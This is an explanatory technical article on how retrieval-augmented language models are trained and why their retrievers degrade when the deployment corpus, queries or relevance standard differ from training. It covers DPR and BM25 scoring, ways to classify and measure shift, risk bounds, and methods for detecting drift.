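# Distribution shift between training and deployment retrieval in retrieval-augmented models

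## How a retrieval-augmented model finds and uses documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model looks up documents before it answers a question. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on what training left in its parameters, which are fixed once training ends. RAG adds a corpus, a collection of documents that the system can search and its operators can update at any time. A retriever scores the documents against the question and returns the top few. A reader, itself a language model, then writes the answer from the question and those documents. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), RAG has become the default way to give a model knowledge that its training data lacked, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news.

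The retriever, and sometimes the reader, is trained on examples from a particular corpus, which is often different from the one users will search.

### From question to answer

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) built DPR, a retriever that much later work copies or uses directly. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, their paper on it, includes the example question "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?"

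Most of the work happens before a question arrives. Karpukhin and colleagues took the 20 December 2018 version of English Wikipedia, removed tables, infoboxes and lists, and cut each article into separate 100-word blocks with the article's title in front, which gave 21,015,324 passages. They built an index, a data structure that lets the retriever find high-scoring passages quickly. When a question arrives, the retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages, where k is a small number (20 to 100 in these experiments), and the reader looks for the answer in them. Their reader could only copy a stretch of text from a passage. Most current systems instead paste the passages into a language model's prompt and let it write freely.

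BM25, the older of the two common ways to score a passage, counts shared words. For a question q and a passage p it computes

$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\cdot\frac{f_t}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\ell_p}{\bar{\ell}}\right)+f_t}$$

Here N is the number of passages in the corpus, n_t the number that contain the word t, f_t the number of times t occurs in p, ℓ_p the length of p, and ℓ̄ the average passage length. An engineer sets the constants k₁ and b. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. Among 21 million passages, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them gets a weight of about 10, and a word that occurs in two million gets about 2.3. The fraction grows as a word recurs in the passage but never reaches 1, so the twentieth "Ireland" adds almost nothing. All the counts come from the corpus being searched, so BM25's weights change with the corpus, without any training.

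A dense retriever such as DPR compares vectors instead. One neural network, the question encoder E_Q, turns the question into a list of 768 numbers, and a separate passage encoder E_P does the same for each passage. The score is the dot product of the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

Both encoders start as copies of BERT, a small pretrained language model. A passage's vector does not depend on the question, so the system can compute all 21 million vectors in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues took about 8.8 hours to do this on eight graphics processors, then 8.5 hours to build the index. Building a BM25 index took roughly half an hour. Any change to the passage encoder means computing every vector again.

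For the question about England and Ireland, BM25's top result was a passage on the governance of British cycling, which mentions both countries several times. DPR returned the article on the Irish Sea, presumably because training had placed "body of water" near "sea" and "channel". BM25 did better on "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?" It matched the rare name and found the actor, while DPR returned a passage about a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl.

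Researchers summarise such comparisons with recall at k. Strictly, this is the share of all relevant passages that appear among the top k. In question answering, it usually means top-k accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer. Top-k accuracy slightly overstates the retriever's performance, because a passage can contain the right words by accident. On the Natural Questions dataset, DPR reached a top-20 accuracy of 78.4% and BM25 59.1%. On SQuAD, whose annotators wrote each question with the passage in front of them and so tended to reuse its words, BM25 scored higher, with 68.8% to DPR's 63.2%.

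### How a dense retriever learns

The encoders learn from examples that pair a question q with one passage that answers it, the positive p⁺, and several that do not, the negatives p₁⁻ to pₙ⁻. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the contrastive loss

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^{+})}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^{+})}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^{-})}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the positive from the candidates if each passage's chance of being picked is proportional to the exponential of its score. The loss is near zero when the positive scores far above every negative. Adding the same constant to all the scores for a question doesn't change the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other passages for the same question. What the encoders learn depends heavily on which negatives are used in training.

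Positive passages come from human annotators if the dataset includes their labels. For datasets with only questions and answers, Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contains the answer. When they tried this on Natural Questions, accuracy was about one point lower than with annotated passages.

Negatives are harder to choose, since nearly everything in the corpus is irrelevant to a given question. In-batch negatives require almost no extra computation, because each question in a training batch uses the other questions' positives as its negatives. A batch of 128 questions thus gives each question 127 negatives. Most of these are easy to reject. For example, the encoders learn little about the difference between the Irish Sea and Irish cycling from a passage on the Ottoman navy. DPR therefore also used hard negatives, which closely resemble the question but don't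 answer it, and took them from the top of BM25's results. On the development questions of Natural Questions, 127 in-batch negatives gave a top-5 accuracy of 55.8%. Adding one BM25 negative per question, shared across the batch, raised it to 65.8%.

Some hard negatives are mislabelled because annotators miss relevant passages, a problem that *RocketQA* (2020) set out to correct. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes retrievers for images of document pages, discards any candidate negative whose similarity to the query is at least 95% of the positive's, because it may be an unlabelled positive.

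This training method is still in use. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses large language models as encoders and 1.6 million training examples, but the loss is essentially the one above, with in-batch negatives and three hard negatives per question. In DPR, both kinds of negative come from the training corpus, so the encoders are never trained to distinguish a good passage from a misleading one from another collection.

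### How the reader uses what comes back

Karpukhin and colleagues trained their reader separately from the retriever. For each question, they gave the reader one passage that contained the answer and 23 that did not, all drawn from the retriever's top 100 results. The reader's training data therefore came from one retriever's output and included that retriever's mistakes.

In 2020 Lewis, Perez and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name RAG and a way to train the two parts together. For a question x, an answer y and retrieved documents z, their model computes

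$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

The retrieval probability p_η(z | x) is proportional to the exponential of the dense retriever's score, which is the dot product of the document and question vectors. The answer probability p_θ(y | x, z) is the chance that the reader writes y after seeing the question and document z. Suppose the retriever gives the Irish Sea passage a probability of 0.7 and the cycling passage 0.3, and the reader would write "Irish Sea" with probability 0.9 given the first passage and 0.2 given the second. Multiplying the two probabilities for each passage and adding the results gives 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. Swapping the retrieval probabilities lowers the total to 0.41, although the reader has not changed. In this version, RAG-Sequence, each term of the sum uses a single document for the whole answer. A variant called RAG-Token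 computes a new sum for each word, so one answer can combine several documents.

Training lowers −log p(y | x) over pairs of questions and answers. Nobody tells the model which document to retrieve. If a document makes the correct answer more likely than the other documents do, training raises its retrieval probability, and "helpful" here means helpful to this reader. Lewis and colleagues started from DPR's encoders, then trained the question encoder and the reader while the document encoder and the index stayed frozen, since updating them would have meant re-encoding the corpus again and again during training. (Leaving the documents outside the parameters also let them replace the whole index after training.)

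"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" scored answers by exact match (EM), the percentage of questions for which the model's answer equals a reference answer after simple normalisation, such as ignoring capital letters. The test is strict. When a Natural Questions item asks for the colour of John Wilkes Booth's hair, "black" is marked wrong because the reference is "jet-black". On that dataset's development questions, RAG-Sequence reached 44.0 EM, compared with 41.2 when DPR's retriever was left entirely frozen and 31.8 when BM25 replaced it. On FEVER, a task of checking claims that are full of names, BM25 did slightly better than the trained retriever.

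The reader can also answer from knowledge stored in its parameters. When no retrieved document contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, RAG still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that retrieval worked. Tang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer doesn't show whether the evidence was missing or the reader didn't use it.

Many systems now involve less training than this. They use a ready-made retriever, and their reader is a general-purpose language model, often one whose weights the developer cannot change. Neither component may ever have been trained on the corpus the system searches.

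### The data behind most of this research

Much of the field's training and testing uses two sets of questions and one copy of Wikipedia. One of the question sets, MS MARCO, was assembled at Microsoft and holds 1,010,916 questions from the logs of the Bing search engine (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016, *MS MARCO*). For each question, Bing supplied about ten passages, and human editors marked the ones they used to write an answer. The search corpus pools all of these passages, 8.8 million in total. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*, call this unrealistic because the corpus contains only passages that Bing had linked to the dataset's own questions, possibly including test questions. A real corpus exists before its users ask their questions, and much of it may answer none of them.

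Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from Google queries of eight words or more, keeping a query only if a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results. They acknowledge that the choice of Wikipedia may introduce biases. The public release has 307,373 training examples. Researchers usually pair the questions with DPR's 21 million passages from December 2018.

Much of this concentration is due to the expense of labelling pairs of questions and passages. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) gathered 19 retrieval datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and news, only eight of which came with any training data. MS MARCO has 532,761 training pairs, while SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check, has 920. This scarcity has led to interest in zero-shot retrieval, meaning retrieval on a dataset from which the retriever had no training examples.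 Convenience also contributes, because short answers, a fixed corpus and public baselines make it easy to compare a new system with older ones, and each paper that does so makes the next more likely to follow. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) still searches the 2018 Wikipedia with DPR, and *Data Curation and Model Souping* (2026) tunes a recent embedding model on MS MARCO.

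BEIR also settled on a common yardstick for retrieval, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results). It gives credit for each relevant document and less credit further down the list. *LaPraDoR* (2022), a paper on a dense retriever, states the formula as

$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

where r_i is the relevance of the document at rank i and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering. If a question has one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document comes first, 0.5 when it comes third, and 0 when it falls outside the top ten. Unlike recall, nDCG can also use graded judgements, such as the scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant) that Craswell and colleagues describe.

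### When the model writes its own queries

In the systems described so far, the retriever runs once, on the user's original question. In a search agent, the language model writes its own queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. Tang and colleagues define an agent by whether the model controls the search, so a model that chooses to stop after one search counts as an agent, but a fixed program that retrieves five times does not.

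Research on agents has reused the older corpus, question sets and metric. *Search-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that searched the 2018 Wikipedia. For each search, E5, a ready-made dense retriever, returned three passages. The training questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page, and exact match was again the measure of success.

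Some early evidence suggests that a retriever's skill carries over to new question sets. Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR on Natural Questions alone and tested it on two smaller question sets. Its top-20 accuracy was only three to five points below that of their best retriever for each set, and still well above BM25's. But the 21 million passages were the same, so the test doesn't show how much of what the model learned would carry over to a different corpus.

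## The kinds of shift and how to measure them

Karpukhin and colleagues' test changed only the questions. A real deployment often changes several things at once.

A retrieval environment is everything that determines which documents the reader receives: the queries, the corpus, the standard of relevance, and the retriever with its index. Distribution shift is a difference between the training and deployment environments.

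Queries can change in subject or in form. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) cites Google's figure that 15% of its daily searches are new. In a search agent, the model writes the queries, so replacing the model changes them even when the users stay the same.

The corpus can change in subject, age or format. Format changes are mostly changes in length. For example, MS MARCO passages average 57 words, while documents in one collection of clinical trials average 920.

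The standard of relevance is the rule for whether a document counts as a correct result. The retriever learns this rule from training pairs, and no component stores it explicitly. In MS MARCO, a passage is in effect relevant if an editor used it to write the answer.

Operators often change the retriever and index. *RAGOps* (2025), a paper on running RAG systems, lists common changes, including a new language model, an adjusted query generator, a different way of splitting documents and a new embedding algorithm.

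Context quality follows from all of these. If the retriever returns passages z₁ to z_k, and rel(q, z) is 1 for a relevant passage and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{context quality}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{rel}(q,z_i)$$

This number omits a lot, including what the irrelevant passages contain. Two systems might each return four relevant passages out of twenty, but the first system's remaining sixteen might be off-topic, while the second's are distractors about the right person in the wrong year.

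Liu and colleagues define robustness to shift by comparing scores. A retriever f is robust within a margin δ if

$$\left|\,\mathcal{R}_M(f;D_{\text{test}},K)-\mathcal{R}_M(f;\tilde{D}_{\text{test}},K)\,\right|\le\delta$$

where R_M is a metric such as recall over the top K results, D_test comes from the same distribution as the training data, and D̃_test comes from a new one. The trouble is that the new questions may simply be harder for every retriever, including one trained on them. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, allow for this in one experiment by dividing each score by that of a retriever fine-tuned on the dataset in question.

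### Two ways to sort shifts

Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *To Adapt or to Annotate*, sort shifts by which probabilities change. Write x for the input (a question and its contexts, meaning passages), y for the answer, s for the source domain where training took place, and t for the target domain where the system will run. There are four cases:

| Case | Inputs | Answers given the inputs |
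|---|---|---|
| No shift | $p_s(x)=p_t(x)$ | $p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x)$ |
| Label shift | $p_s(x)=p_t(x)$ | $p_s(y\mid x)\neq p_t(y\mid x)$ |
| Covariate shift | $p_s(x)\neq p_t(x)$ | $p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x)$ |
| Full shift | $p_s(x)\neq p_t(x)$ | $p_s(y\mid x)\neq p_t(y\mid x)$ |

(Elsewhere in machine learning, "label shift" usually means a change in how common each answer is, and the second row goes by "concept shift".)

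Suppose a system trained on Wikipedia is deployed on medical abstracts. The shift is covariate if a good reader of those abstracts would answer as the source reader does. It is full if the users also want a different kind of answer from the same text, such as a dosage where the training data would have given a drug's name.

In *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023) sort shifts by what a person would notice about the data. Their baseline is MS MARCO, with queries of five or six words. Domain shift is a change of subject, as in NFCorpus (medicine), FiQA (finance) and a set of technical questions. Relevance shift is a change in what counts as a correct result, as in Touché-2020, an argument-retrieval set, and the part of SciFact in which the correct document refutes the claim. Format shift is a change in the length of queries or documents.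 Queries in Tip of My Tongue average 144 words because users are describing something whose name they have forgotten. Documents in Quora are themselves questions and average 12.5 words.

The two schemes classify relevance shift differently. Weller and colleagues study ranking, where the output is a relevance judgement, so domain and format shift change the inputs, and relevance shift changes the output given the input. For Dua and colleagues, the output is the final answer, and the input x already includes the passages. They measure a match in x by how highly the retriever scores the correct passage for the question, so a pure relevance shift would count as a change of inputs.

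The two schemes also classify biomedical data differently. BioASQ consists of biomedical questions over PubMed, a database of research abstracts. It would count as a plain domain shift under Weller and colleagues' scheme, but Dua and colleagues' test classifies it as label shift, which means that the inputs match. By "match" they mean that the two distributions are "compatible", though not necessarily equal.

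Weller and colleagues' own categories overlap too. In ArguAna, the query is an argument and the right document is its best counterargument. This fits their description of relevance shift as "finding the opposite or a counterargument", but they file ArguAna under long queries because its queries average 197 words. When a language model's expansion turned these queries into shorter ones, MonoT5-Small, a small model that re-orders search results, improved from 21.1 to 43.8 nDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100), so length was much of the problem for that model. Several dense retrievers got worse with the same change.

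### Four hard cases

Replacing an encyclopedia with a newer copy is a mild covariate shift, concentrated in a few questions. The subject, format and standard of relevance stay the same, and most questions have the same right passage as before. For a question about a recent event, the answer changes because the passage changes, and a reader that could extract the old answer can probably extract the new one. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat updates to a corpus separately from a move to a new one. Updates can still cause retrieval errors, which Ko and colleagues illustrate with the query "Tell me how the Willow works!" A retriever that learned about Taylor Swift's song "Willow" may return a passage about the song when the user means Google's newer quantum chip of the same name.

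With a company's internal notes, nearly everything changes. Employees use project names that no public corpus contains, and a note may be one line or thirty pages. The standard of relevance probably changes too, since the right result may be the latest approved version even though five superseded drafts may match the query just as closely. The likely label is "full shift", but an engineer can't tell from it whether to fix document splitting, the retriever's vocabulary or version handling. Weller and colleagues' categories are more useful for making that choice.

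A dense retriever can fail at finding counterarguments because it was trained to place a query near passages that answer it, and the passages nearest an argument often agree with it. Similarity is a poor guide only when the corpus also holds many similar documents on the wrong side. Contriever, a dense retriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, scored 76.4 nDCG@10 on the refuted claims from SciFact, compared with 62.3 on one set of MS MARCO test queries and 24.8 on Touché-2020. In SciFact, a paper that refutes a claim is still about that claim, and the corpus has only 5,183 documents to compete with it.

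In the fourth case, a new retriever searches the same corpus, and users ask the same questions. The reader receives different passages, in a different order and with different mistakes. This is covariate shift for the reader, because its input x includes the passages, even though there is no domain, relevance or format shift. Whether a change counts as shift can therefore depend on the component being considered.

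There is also a halfway version, in which an operator updates the embedding model but keeps the old index to avoid encoding every document again. New query vectors then meet old document vectors. *Query Drift Compensation* (2025) defines the resulting drift for a query as

$$\delta=q^{\text{new}}-q^{\text{old}}$$

and subtracts an estimate of it from each new query vector. It must estimate the drift from current queries, since the older training queries are no longer available.

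### Misses and conflicts

A retrieval miss occurs when the corpus contains the right passage but the retriever fails to return it. Misses happen even without shift. DPR was trained on Natural Questions, yet for more than a fifth of the test questions from that dataset, none of its top 20 passages contained the answer. Shift is a difference between distributions, so a single miss can't establish it. A rise in the miss rate is evidence of shift, provided the questions have not just become harder.

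Ko and colleagues blur this distinction by defining a document as out of distribution (OOD) if the retriever fails to return it in the top K for a query to which it is relevant. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, count about 493 relevant documents per query in TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about the pandemic. With K at 100, as in Ko and colleagues' tests, even a perfect retriever could return only about a fifth of them, and the definition would call the rest out of distribution. The retriever BGE returned 16.5%, which is close to that maximum.

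A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a retrieved document and what the reader learned in training, for example when a current page names a different prime minister from the one in the reader's parameters. Conflicts can occur even when the retriever works perfectly. A newer corpus makes them more common, so they can result from shift, but old pages in the training corpus produce them too. They also need a different remedy from shift, because a better retriever does not determine whether the reader should use the document or its parameters.

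Monitoring tools benefit from treating these failures separately. *LatentAudit* (2026), which checks whether a reader model's answer follows from the retrieved text, tests contradictions, retrieval misses and partly supported answers separately. It distinguished contradictions and retrieval misses from faithful answers much more clearly than it did partly supported answers.

### A test with 100 labelled examples

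Dua and colleagues' generalizability test checks whether a source-trained model carries useful information about the target domain or does little better than a uniform guess. It needs about 100 labelled target examples.

The first stage tests the retriever. For each question q, take the correct passage c_g and a sample C of passages from the corpus, and compute

$$p(q,c_g)=\frac{\text{score}(q,c_g)}{\sum_{c\in C}\text{score}(q,c)}$$

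where score(q, c) is the score that the retriever gives passage c. (For the result to be a probability, the scores must be positive, as they are after taking exponentials.) Sampling keeps the calculation affordable and prevents millions of irrelevant passages from swamping the sum. Doing the same for every passage in the sample gives a distribution. The test then measures how far this distribution lies from a uniform one, d_u, and from the "gold" one that puts all its probability on the correct passage, d_g. It averages both over the examples. If d_u is larger than d_g, the retriever counts as compatible with the new domain.

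The test uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum total of probability moved times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into another. Suppose there are four candidates, all one unit apart, and the retriever gives the correct one 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The distance is 0.45 from uniform and 0.30 from gold, which puts all the probability on the correct passage, so this question counts towards compatibility. If the retriever instead gives the correct passage 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the distances are 0.15 and 0.60, and the question counts against compatibility.

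The second stage does much the same for the reader. It computes the probability of the correct answer a_g relative to a sample A of possible answers:

$$p(a_g\mid q,c_q)=\frac{\prod_t \mathcal{M}(a_g^t\mid a_g^{<t},q,c_q)}{\sum_{a_k\in A}\prod_t \mathcal{M}(a_k^t\mid a_k^{<t},q,c_q)}$$

Here c_q is the set of retrieved passages, and M gives the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. Readers spread their probability more evenly than retrievers do, partly because every candidate is a grammatical phrase. Dua and colleagues therefore take the reader's distance from uniform on 100 source examples (0.2925) as a reference point and subtract its distance from uniform on the target. A difference near zero means the answers match.

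The results follow, with the retriever column apparently giving d_u − d_g:

| Dataset | Corpus | Retriever | Reader | Assigned type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Wikipedia | 0.62 | −0.01 | No shift |
| BioASQ | PubMed | 0.30 | 0.18 | Label |
| Quasar-T | Reddit | 0.20 | 0.17 | Label |
| NewsQA | CNN/Daily Mail | −0.20 | 0.18 | Full |
| Quasar-S | Stack Overflow | −0.67 | 0.08 | Covariate |
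| CliCR | PubMed | −0.88 | 0.24 | Full |

Dua and colleagues also study COLIEE, a set of yes-or-no questions on Japanese law, but give no values for it.

BioASQ and CliCR share a corpus but have opposite results on the retriever test. BioASQ contains ordinary questions, while CliCR contains sentences about clinical cases with a blank for the model to fill. Knowing that a system will search PubMed is therefore not enough to predict the kind of shift.

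The test has some predictive value. Dua and colleagues expected remedies that use no labelled target data to help more under label or covariate shift than under full shift. These remedies raised F1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) by an average of 8.5 points under label or covariate shift and 3.5 points under full shift. The comparison is based on only five datasets.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the test. It counts the reader's 0.08 on Quasar-S as a match but not its 0.17 on Quasar-T, with no stated cut-off between them. The second stage, as described, uses only the distance from uniform, so a reader that confidently preferred wrong answers could pass. SearchQA, Quasar-S and Quasar-T also have no annotated correct passages, so the test presumably used passages containing the answer string, which Dua and colleagues found often don't support the answer.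 The table supports their remark that "actually determining the type of shift is quite challenging".

### A guarantee within a known distance

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) bounds a system's risk under distribution shift without classifying the shift. It measures risk, a number from 0 to 1 such as one minus the answer's overlap with the reference, on a calibration set of questions with reference answers. Its theorem then gives an upper bound on the average risk for any test distribution close enough to the calibration distribution.

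"Close" refers to the Hellinger distance, which for two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes z is

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_z\sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Let R̂ be the average risk on the calibration data, V̂ its variance, and ρ the largest distance the operator wants to allow for. The main part of the bound is

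$$\hat{R}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-\hat{R})+2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\hat{V}}$$

Further terms account for the limited size of the calibration set and shrink as the set grows. The full bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the experiments set δ to 0.1. With a calibration risk of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the expression above gives 0.27 at a distance of 0.1, 0.37 at 0.2, and 0.75 at 0.5. The variance matters because a shift does most harm when it moves probability towards questions the system already answered badly, and a system with uneven results has more of those.

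The theorem assumes independent calibration samples, a bounded risk and a true distance no greater than ρ. It also assumes a fixed system, so only the questions and reference answers may shift. Re-indexing the corpus or replacing the retriever changes the risk being measured and requires a new calibration. The theorem therefore does not cover two of the four hard cases above.

Kang and colleagues tested the bound with Llama-2-7b on tasks such as writing email subject lines, where retrieval supplied worked examples for the model to imitate rather than evidence. They made shifted test sets by reweighting existing samples, so they knew the distance exactly. The observed risks stayed under the bound, which remained informative up to a distance of about 0.2.

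If a topic grows from 10% of the questions to about a third, and nothing else changes, the distance is roughly 0.2. Unfamiliar questions reach that allowance at a much smaller share. The distance is already 0.2 when 8% of the questions in use are of a kind with zero probability in the calibration distribution, however well the other 92% match. A move from Wikipedia trivia to internal notes far exceeds the allowance.

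In practice a deployer could not know the distance, because it covers questions and answers jointly and the deployer lacks the answers. Sorting questions into topics and comparing the topics' shares gives a usable number, but merging outcomes never increases a Hellinger distance, so this number is a lower bound on the true distance and the theorem needs an upper bound. Kang and colleagues suggest rejecting out-of-scope samples or re-weighting the calibration set to resemble the test distribution, which requires a good idea of that distribution. They also say that calibration data is difficult to collect in practice. A deployer who can label enough real questions might as well calibrate on them and do without ρ.

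*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) supports this pessimism. It considers an operator who promises to answer at least a certain share of questions automatically while keeping the error rate among those answers under a limit. It allows covariate shift in which no question becomes more than a fixed number of times likelier. Liu, Qiao and colleagues prove that if the operator doesn't know how much likelier each question has become (its weight), no procedure can certify both promises over the whole class of such shifts, however much data it has. Extra assumptions about the structure of the shift make a certificate possible but rarely obtainable. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified 583 when given the true weights and 8 when it had to estimate them. It never certified wrongly. It refused to certify on a real shift from SQuAD's Wikipedia questions to NewsQA.

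Some operators will skip such checks and reuse a confidence threshold tuned on one dataset. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested this on language models answering without retrieval and found that the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets. Kotte also shows a simple way to check whether a target is practical. If a model errs on a share μ of the deployment questions and the target error rate is α, any method must decline to answer at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions to meet the target. With an error rate of 40% and a target of 10%, that is a third of the questions. This check requires only enough labels to estimate μ.

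### Detecting shift in a running system

Most operators have few labels or none, and recent methods try to do without them.

Before a new corpus has any users, an operator has only the documents to work with. Ko and colleagues designed GradNormIR for this situation. It treats each document as a query, randomly blanks out a small part of the document's encoding, and finds the nearest other documents, which it treats as correct results. For each of these, it picks similar documents from the remainder as hard negatives. It then computes the contrastive loss and the size of its gradient, which indicates how strongly the loss would change the retriever's parameters. A large gradient suggests that the retriever's representation of the document is unstable. The method flags a document if its gradient exceeds a threshold set on 3,000 Natural Questions passages, and it flags the whole corpus if more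 than half of the documents are flagged.

On ten BEIR datasets, BGE retrieved 73.5% of relevant documents overall and 65.0% of the flagged ones, so the signal is real but modest, and nearly all of it comes from a few datasets. On DBPedia, the rate was 59.7% overall and 31.5% for flagged documents, while on the financial dataset FiQA it was 80.3% and 79.2%. The flags for whole corpora were more useful. Ko and colleagues fed the ten datasets to Contriever in sequence and retrained it only on the six that the method flagged. From the sixth dataset on, this gave better average recall than retraining on every dataset. They acknowledge that the method can't detect a change in the queries.

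An operator can check whether incoming queries fall outside what the corpus covers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) projects each query's vector onto the main directions of variation among the document vectors, keeps the directions that best separate known in-domain from out-of-domain queries, and classifies new queries by their position along them. *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?* (2024) computes a p-value by comparing a new query's score with the scores of queries that the corpus is known to cover. One possible score is the entropy of the retrieval probabilities, which is high when the retriever spreads them over many documents. Both methods test whether the corpus covers a query, not whether the query resembles the retriever's training queries. A corpus may fully answer a question in words that the retriever never learned to match, and if the retriever confidently places that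 question near the wrong documents, neither method would give a warning.

No single signal detects shift well in every setting. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports that, in tests on models for programming code, the query–document matching score detected one kind of shift in code search with an AUROC of 87%, while detectors for classification tasks stayed below 59% on another kind. AUROC is the chance that a shifted example gets a higher alarm score than an unshifted one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

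Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift, even correctly, does not show how it affects the model. They reproduce the observed change in older data with known labels and measure the model's performance on that data. This requires them to distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the data pipeline, such as a retrieval system's document parser starting to drop tables. They tested the approach on other kinds of prediction, such as which customers will leave, but not on retrieval.

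A language model can also judge the search results continuously, but the judge itself can shift. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, stores the average score and alert rate of every run and compares each new run with two earlier periods, partly because a provider may replace the judge model without notice.

Joshi and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase developed an audit, Re:CAP, to find what the retriever missed, since scores for the final answer can't show it. The audit lists the topics that the answer and its retrieved documents already cover, then has a language model write questions about apparent gaps. Each question must repeat a name, number or date from the original query or answer. The same retriever runs these questions, and a judge model keeps the documents that add a new topic. In live production traffic, human annotators found that 73.9% of 180 recovered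 documents added information to the original answer. An audit takes 250 to 500 model calls per query, so it suits a sample of queries before changing the index, embedding model or ranker.

The audit is meant to find more gaps when retrieval gets worse. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several documents, it found an average of 0.28 more gaps per query with BM25 alone than with BM25 combined with a dense retriever. But repeated runs of the same audit had a standard deviation of 0.19, so a single before-and-after comparison could easily miss a change of that size.

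## Why a retriever misjudges documents from an unfamiliar corpus

The checks described so far can show that a retriever does badly on a new corpus, but rarely why. Research points to several causes, most of which come from how the encoders were trained and affect any kind of search. One matters only when the index uses approximate search to save time.

### Distinctions that training never required

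The contrastive loss compares a positive passage only with the negatives in the same training step. Write s₊ for the positive's score, s_j for the score of negative j, and p₊ and p_j for their shares of the total after taking exponentials. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_+}=p_+-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=p_j$$

Training therefore pushes each negative's score down in proportion to p_j. Suppose the positive scores 10, a hard negative 9 and an easy negative 2. Then p_j is about 0.27 for the hard negative and 0.0002 for the easy one, so training pushes the hard negative down roughly 1,100 times as strongly. Once a negative scores far below the positive, the encoders learn almost nothing more from it.

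Take the question "Does metoprolol cause insomnia?" Few pages on the general web mention metoprolol, a heart drug, so an encoder trained there can bring the loss close to zero just by matching the drug's name. But a cardiology collection may hold thousands of papers on metoprolol. The encoder must then tell a paper about side effects from one about dosage or survival, which its training did little to teach it.

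Hard negatives reduce this problem, because BM25's top results for the question would include other pages about metoprolol. But hard negatives also come from the training corpus, so if it contains no clinical trial reports, the encoders are not trained to tell two such reports apart.

Pretraining on text about many subjects also helps, since the encoders may already represent the difference between dosage and side effects. This benefit is limited because retrieval training gives a model better access to what it learned in pretraining but leaves it constrained by that knowledge, according to work by Reichman and Heck cited in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025).

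### How much a word is worth

A simple version of BM25's rarity weight is ln(N/df), where df, the document frequency, is the number of the corpus's N documents that contain the word. Here are invented counts for the metoprolol question:

| Word | Web pages, of 1,000,000 | Weight | Cardiology papers, of 10,000 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metoprolol | 100 | 9.2 | 6,000 | 0.5 |
| insomnia | 2,000 | 6.2 | 50 | 5.3 |

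On the web, a page that mentions only the drug outranks a page that mentions only insomnia. In the cardiology collection the order reverses, and "insomnia" decides which of the 6,000 metoprolol papers come first. (The full BM25 formula given earlier would even assign the drug a weight of −0.4, because it penalises words found in more than half of the documents. The Lucene search library adds 1 inside the logarithm, which brings the weight back to 0.5.)

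BM25 recomputes these weights from the new corpus when an operator indexes it. A frozen encoder has no such counts, so it applies whatever it learned about the importance of drug names, unchanged, to the cardiology papers. If the drug's name dominates the question's vector, all 6,000 papers lie about equally close to that vector. Some newer encoders take statistics from the target corpus as an extra input, which is one of the adaptations discussed later.

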